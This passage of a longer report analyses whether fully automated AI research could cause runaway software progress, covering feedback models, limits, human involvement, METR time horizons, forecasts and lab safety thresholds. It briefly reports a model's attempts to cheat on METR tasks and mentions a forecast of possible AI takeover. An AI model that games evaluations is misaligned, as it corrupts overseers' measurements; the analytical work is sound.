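| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both columns. In the first, the difficulty triples each time the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In the second, the difficulty rises by only half, so each doubling takes less time, and the calculated workforce becomes infinite after eight months.

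Eth and Davidson define the return to research, *r*, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress explodes if *r* is above 1. They took estimates from fields where researchers had recorded both how much algorithms improved and the effort behind it. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

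These figures leave out gains in what AI can do and improvements made after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have found much less. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of the final range, and the return in the later calibration is exactly 1. By these numbers, full automation would bring a laboratory from clearly below the threshold to near it, and a shortage of chips for experiments could still keep it below.

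Eth and Davidson estimate that software was doubling in efficiency about every six months when they wrote, and that abundant AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even when *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

They conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, but are not confident either way. They acknowledge that the number of people in a field is a crude measure of its research effort, and that the image-recognition estimate is about the cost of training a model, while their argument depends on the cost of running one. Predicting an explosion from historical growth rates, which Epoch AI describes as the conventional approach, also assumes that a laboratory can keep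 millions of AI researchers usefully busy.

### Feedback between research fields

Davidson and colleagues drop the assumption that only software improves, and let advances in one field speed up research in others, both directly and through the extra income they generate.

Two fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together if progress in each speeds up research in the other. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Each field alone is at 0.7, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is above it. With many fields of unequal strength, the test uses a matrix of each field's effects on itself and the others. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures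 the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of tasks in other sectors are. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. This result is an extrapolation, and some of the feedback loops behind it depend on factories and power stations, which take a long time to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower. They also point to local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

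AI companies already have a small economic loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for chips. But most research money comes from investors, so the strength of this loop depends on their expectations as well as on revenue.

Companies can play the same role as fields. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the industry as a whole could be above the threshold even if every laboratory is below it. An advance at one company improves the tools at a second, whose work later benefits the first. If so, estimates from a single company, like the 9%, could miss part of the feedback.

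These models mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labor explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve rapidly only at work that a program can check, such as speeding up algorithms, while its other abilities improved at an ordinary rate.

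### Why ideas might run out

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that keeping progress at a steady percentage rate takes a growing number of researchers. This means the first term in the condition above is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same, so without help from AI, a constant number of researchers would make slower and slower progress.

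Fixed chips could make this worse. The table of estimates shows algorithms improving faster for the largest models than for small ones, which may mean that many discoveries only pay off with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling *T* after that raises capability to 400. Under this formula, an automated laboratory with no new chips could find a great many better algorithms and get no more capable AI. The truth is probably less extreme, but nobody has measured how much less.

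Early gains can also be a poor guide to later progress. Suppose a training method has two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but by Amdahl's law further improvements can't bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Someone who measured the feedback during the first improvement might find it above 1 and wrongly expect similar progress the following year.

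Burtsev models the same thing with the ratio of the strength of AI's feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. Progress amplifies itself while the ratio is above 1. In his reference case, research gets harder at a faster rate as the field approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve. If the feedback strength stayed at 5, a value invented for illustration, the ratio would be 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway to the limit and 0.5 four fifths of the way there. It would fall to 1 at 60% of the way, and progress would stop amplifying itself. A new scientific approach could move the limit and restart the amplification.

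Eth and Davidson accept that returns must eventually fall to zero, but they see no reason for the limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all the research. Human ability varies a lot, which suggests that much higher levels are possible. They also expect AI companies to train such a system with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, so training could become more efficient. This is a reasonable argument for a distant limit, but it doesn't show how quickly progress would get harder before reaching it.

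### How long one trip around the loop takes

Ord's objection concerns how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. A trip starts when an AI system begins work on an improvement and ends when the improved system can begin work on the next one. It might take seconds for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, months for a new pretraining run, and decades for a new way of making chips.

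The usual equations treat this feedback as instantaneous, so growth even slightly faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date, as in the 1.2 column of the first table and the example with papers. Ord shows that this result disappears if the loop has a minimum length. A system that improves in steps would have to complete infinitely many of them in a finite time to reach infinity. If every step takes at least a day, it can complete at most 365 in a year, and their total is finite however large the steps are.

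The steps must also shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, and computers reach infinite speed after four years. If the *n*th step instead took 1/*n* of a year, the steps would still shrink toward zero, but their total time would be infinite, so computers would never reach infinite speed.

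Progress can still be fast when the generation time has a minimum. Suppose an AI system doubles its capability each generation, and the first five generations take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If the generation time kept halving, capability would become infinite after 32 months. If it can't fall below one month, capability rises 32-fold in the first 31 months and then doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, until some other limit applies.

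Ord expects something like four phases, in which progress would grow exponentially at human speed, then faster than exponentially as AI shortened the research loop, then exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off. He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

Eth and Davidson had foreseen a milder form of the problem, since training a new model can take months. They answered that better algorithms also shorten training. A laboratory with 30 times the efficiency could use a factor of three to shorten its training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. This works as long as companies keep finding such savings, and researchers disagree about how far the savings can go. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, because the fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes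 AI better at research. Burtsev's model leads to a similar limit. If each gain in capability produces a gain 1.5 times as large one development cycle later, extra researchers and chips can't make the gains grow faster than 1.5-fold per cycle.

The same analysis makes measurements like the one at Anthropic less informative about whether progress will approach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback and an elasticity describes only its present state. Ord still counts a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as limited evidence against it.

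### Acceleration with people, automation without acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration could start well before AI works alone, while people still work on every project. Suppose that AI labor is plentiful, chips don't limit research, and Amdahl's law applies, so output is inversely proportional to the human share of the work. The 12-fold gain that the calibration requires over 16 index points would then come from a fall in the human share from 50% to about 4%. If extra AI work could partly replace human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a fall to about 15% would be enough.

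It would meet the condition only as long as the human share of the work kept falling. If the last 4% could not be automated, output would stop rising at 25 times what people produce by hand. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the acceleration can begin while people still do some of the work, but it can't continue indefinitely unless their share shrinks toward zero.

Conversely, a laboratory could remove every human step and then slow down. In Eth and Davidson's example where *r* is 0.7, the first doubling after automation takes a month, and each later one takes about 35% longer. After six doublings, or roughly 14 months, software is 64 times as efficient as on the day of full automation. The seventh doubling takes about six months, as long as a doubling took when people were doing the research. The laboratory can speed up again by buying more chips, but then it depends on an outside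 input.

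## What signs would come before the change?

Human time per finished project is an imperfect guide to when people will stop limiting the pace of research, but it is better than the rate at which AI models improve, the figure that gets the most attention. That rate doesn't distinguish a laboratory that removes its last human step but speeds up only briefly from one that speeds up a great deal while people still work on every project.

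### Extending the right trend

In the laboratory with 900 times as much AI labor as human labor and an elasticity of substitution of zero, people limit output until their share of the work falls to about 0.11%. If that share is 10% today and halves every four months, it will reach 0.11% after about 6.5 halvings, or 26 months.

| Month | Human share | Human time in a 40-hour project | Output relative to people alone |
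|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4 hours | 10 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 1 hour | 40 |
| 16 | 0.63% | 15 minutes | 160 |
| 24 | 0.16% | 4 minutes | 640 |
| 26 | 0.11% | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 900 |
| 36 | 0.02% | 28 seconds | 900 |

Someone who watched only output would see it double every four months for two years and might expect it to reach about 5,000 times the human level by month 36. Instead, output stops growing at 900 times the human level because the laboratory is short of AI labor after month 26. Human time per project keeps halving throughout.

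Output misleads in the other direction if the human share falls by ten percentage points a year, because nearly all the gain then comes in the tenth year. A chart of the human share would show a steady decline toward that year from the start. Output also rises when a company hires people or buys chips, even without more automation.

The starting point affects the timeline less than the pace does. From a human share of 32%, roughly Anthropic's figure in August, the decline takes 33 months instead of 26. From the original starting point, it takes almost four years if the share halves every seven months instead of every four.

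The estimate that the human share of the work halves every four months comes from METR's chart of task lengths, which have doubled about that often. It assumes that the work between human checks doubles at the same rate, and that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. The real pace is unknown because OpenAI and Anthropic have published success rates and shares of work, but not human hours per project.

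OpenAI's success rates suggest a pace several times slower than the illustration's. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to finish alone fell from 77% to 54%, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it fell from 87% to 65%. If people did all the failed work themselves, their share of the work was halving every 14 to 17 months. At that rate, the 6.5 halvings would take between seven and ten years. This estimate is crude, since people often only correct a nearly finished task, and staff may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved. But it is the closest thing to a measurement of the pace.

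A steady halving also averages over steps that don't shrink steadily. A step that AI can't do stays at full size until some model can do it, and one that people choose to keep stays until somebody drops it. If a laboratory reserves six minutes per project for a person's approval, the human share can't fall below 0.25% and output can't exceed 400 times the human level. Any extrapolation should therefore track the hours spent choosing, checking and approving separately from the hours spent coding.

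### Four measures that would tell the views apart

People who expect a threshold soon and people who expect steady growth can agree on nearly all the published figures, but they should disagree about these four.

| Measure | If AI is close to doing whole projects alone | If people stay involved and output grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per finished project | Keep falling, including the hours for choosing and judging | Fall for coding and analysis, then level off at the hours for choosing and judging |
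| Interventions per task | Fall even on tasks that would take a person days | Fall on short tasks, while staff delegate longer ones and step in as often as before |
| Output gained from doubling the agents, with the same staff | Grows from year to year | Stays small or shrinks |
| Share of chips that run agents | Keeps rising until experiments run short of chips | Levels off once staff can't direct more agents |

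Human interventions should be counted on tasks of the same length. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff could report the same number per task for years while the typical task grew from an hour to a week, which would be major progress. The most useful figure is the share of tasks of a given length that need no intervention, because removing the last of several check-ins can shorten a chain of experiments more than removing all the others.

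The doubling test gives early warning only if AI work can partly replace human work. Suppose the laboratory doubles its AI labor from 900 to 1,800 times its human labor. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by 4% when people do 10% of the work and by 84% when they do 1%, so the gain grows long before AI takes over the last human step. With an elasticity of zero, output does not rise when people do 10%, 1% or even 0.2% of the work, but it doubles once human labor no longer limits it. A laboratory that gets little from extra agents may therefore be far from the threshold or very near it. A small gain could also result from agents repeating each other's work or from a shortage of chips.

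The split of chips also matters for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of a 9% gain per index point, below the required 15%, on engineers' own reports. They also give a second way to estimate the gain, multiplying the share of research spending used to run agents by the value of smarter agents relative to more agents. Older work on the tradeoff between training compute and running compute implies that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more agents.

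If agents took a fifth of the research budget, this method would give a gain of 3% to 6% per point. A gain of 15% would require at least half of the budget, and possibly all of it, to go to agents. By this estimate, a laboratory nearing self-sustaining acceleration should be spending most of its research money on running AI. The method assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly, and the trade-off figure dates from 2023. The method also casts doubt on the 9% figure, which would require agents to take 30% to 60% of spending already, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think the present share is low.

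### What researchers have asked companies to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of measures, with fourteen. Some are experiments, such as testing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others draw on company records, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing power, or use software that sorts what is on researchers' screens into categories such as coding, reading AI output and meetings. This software comes closest to measuring human hours per project, but it misses thinking done away from the screen, where people may make many of their choices.

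They warn against relying too heavily on headcount. Human labor should become more valuable before full automation because each person directs more AI work, so a company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needs far fewer. The hundred-researcher laboratory follows this pattern at its cap, where each additional person adds ten projects a week.

Another of their measures, a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, would show changes that barely affect records of working time, such as a company's decision to drop an approval that takes two minutes.

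Cunningham and colleagues want different data because they are trying to estimate the strength of a feedback loop. They ask for the computing power behind models trained since 2024, the division of research spending among people, experiments and agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They list the existing evidence on agents' share of spending as "No data available". Their ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labor and computing power, but that is expensive, so they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling either one alone helps little and doubling both helps a lot, neither can replace the other.

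| Proposed measurement | Proposed by | What existed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Chan and colleagues | Not among OpenAI's or Anthropic's autumn figures |
| Division of chips among agents, experiments and training | Both groups | OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in the share for coding agents, but not the share |
| People alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same task | Both groups | METR compared AI with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, without mixed teams |
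| Managers' estimates with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both | Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their agents |
| Share of advances that AI produces | Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI asked specialists where the main ideas behind two models came from |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, calls measures of this kind lagging proxies. The term fits staff surveys and efficiency gains, which measure automation after it has happened, but it fits tests of what AI can do alone less well, since a company may take months to change how it works after a model becomes capable.

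### More agents on one problem

Trammell proposed an experiment that outsiders could run, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a NanoGPT model faster, for the same length of time. Research slows down both because agents repeat one another's work and because the problem gets harder as the easy improvements are used up. Holding the time fixed isolates the first effect. He would then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see whether that changes the number at which extra agents stop helping.

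The closest work to this so far is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which ranged from code for graphics chips to formal mathematics, and a program scored every attempt. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model. In one arrangement, up to 100 agents worked independently and the best result counted. In another, agents could post and read notes on a shared forum.

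Adding more independent agents soon brought diminishing returns. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. This is mostly because, when scores vary around an average, the best score rises only slowly as the number of attempts grows. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12. Going from 100 agents to 200 would raise the expected best score by just under three points.

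Putting all the agents in one team didn't solve this. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Across all 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27% higher on average than 100 independent agents. Doubling the budget from 10 agents to 20 raised the score by about 13% when they worked in teams of ten and by about 6% when they worked alone. Giving each team a manager who assigned the work made the teams do worse. So these tasks have a low limit on how many copies are useful, and better organization raises it.

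One result seems to conflict with the idea that speeding up an agent helps more than adding copies. On the graph task, letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six, which is equivalent to doubling its speed, raised its average score by 0.7 points, while adding a second agent for six hours raised it by 5.4. Once a lone agent has settled on an approach, more time or speed may help it little.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents on four tasks. The four agents did better on three tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on training a small language model, the task closest to Trammell's suggestion. Letting agents talk to one another didn't prevent a plateau either. Having them periodically discard their accumulated working sessions did help, and on one programming task it left the team 15% ahead of the parallel agents.

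Both studies measure the best answer to a single problem. A laboratory with 10,000 agents would spread them over many problems, where they would duplicate each other's work less. The results are therefore a reason for caution about putting many copies on one problem, but a poor estimate of what a whole laboratory would gain. The studies also used far fewer agents (four, or a hundred running on a small model) than the hundreds of thousands in scenarios for full automation.

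### METR's time horizon as a predictor

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in May.

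METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. To estimate how long a task a model can handle, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest, so METR's estimate for it ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Attempts to cheat, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, add to the uncertainty. The measurements therefore become unreliable well before they reach the 40-hour project, let alone a research program.

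The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would move a forecast date by about five months. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would also change the doubling time.

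Successive doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time, so extrapolating the recent trend is more defensible than extrapolating the early one.

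A bigger problem is that an agent's horizon is the length of task it completes only half the time. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon and is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work. It would complete 80% of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. To finish 40-hour projects 99% of the time, it would need a horizon of about 2,760 hours, which is more than a working year. That would take 7.4 more doublings, or 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

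Real models do worse than this assumption predicts. In March 2026, the best horizon at 50% success was about 12 hours. The calculation would then give almost four hours at 80% success, but Chan and colleagues reported a best of 1 hour and 10 minutes. Models apparently fail some tasks for reasons other than length.

A 50% success rate is enough if a program can recognize a correct answer, because seven independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time. If only a person can recognize it, someone has to read every attempt, so a longer time horizon saves time only when reading is much quicker than doing the work.

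METR's tasks are of the first kind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences from real work, including automatic scoring, no dealings with other agents and few penalties for mistakes, and concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, since the measure does track something that has improved a great deal across successive models. But his point about automatic scoring matters for the last steps left to humans, because no program can score most of them. Naam finds that the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply.

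METR has started to test judgment directly. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

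Other evidence on judgment looks better for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Mythos Preview's choice beat the human researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing well between options within a project is probably a different skill from coming up with something worth building, and an early sign of the change would be AI starting to do the latter well. The first AI-designed evaluation that METR's own staff wanted to use would be more useful to a forecaster than another doubling on tasks that a program can score.

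### Dates and thresholds

The forecasts and company targets refer to different events. OpenAI aims to follow its research intern with an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a sequence of milestones that includes an automated coder that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a superhuman AI researcher that could automate AI research completely, and a later system that could do every task people do on a computer. With only an automated coder, people would still have to choose the work and judge the results, so Amdahl's law would still limit how much the laboratory could speed up.

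Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR reported in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project on this, which implies that the group thinks it more likely than not. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

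These revisions followed a measurement of output, which can't show how close the last human step is to being automated. Mowshowitz objects for a different reason. He thinks METR's report added little to what the companies had already said, so anyone it persuaded should have changed their forecast months earlier.

The companies' safety thresholds mostly concern speed as well. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed its early warning threshold in July, at about a twofold acceleration, with people still involved in all the research Anthropic measured. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "High" AI self-improvement capability as helping as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" meant full automation, or progress five times as fast for several months. *2027*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's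 latest system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High. By these definitions, a model goes from being a very good research tool to research labor only when it reaches Critical.

None of these levels is tied to the hours people work, how often they intervene or how chips are divided, which would show people leaving the research process. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, as of October, the companies that report automation measures had not proposed any value for those measures that would trigger limits.
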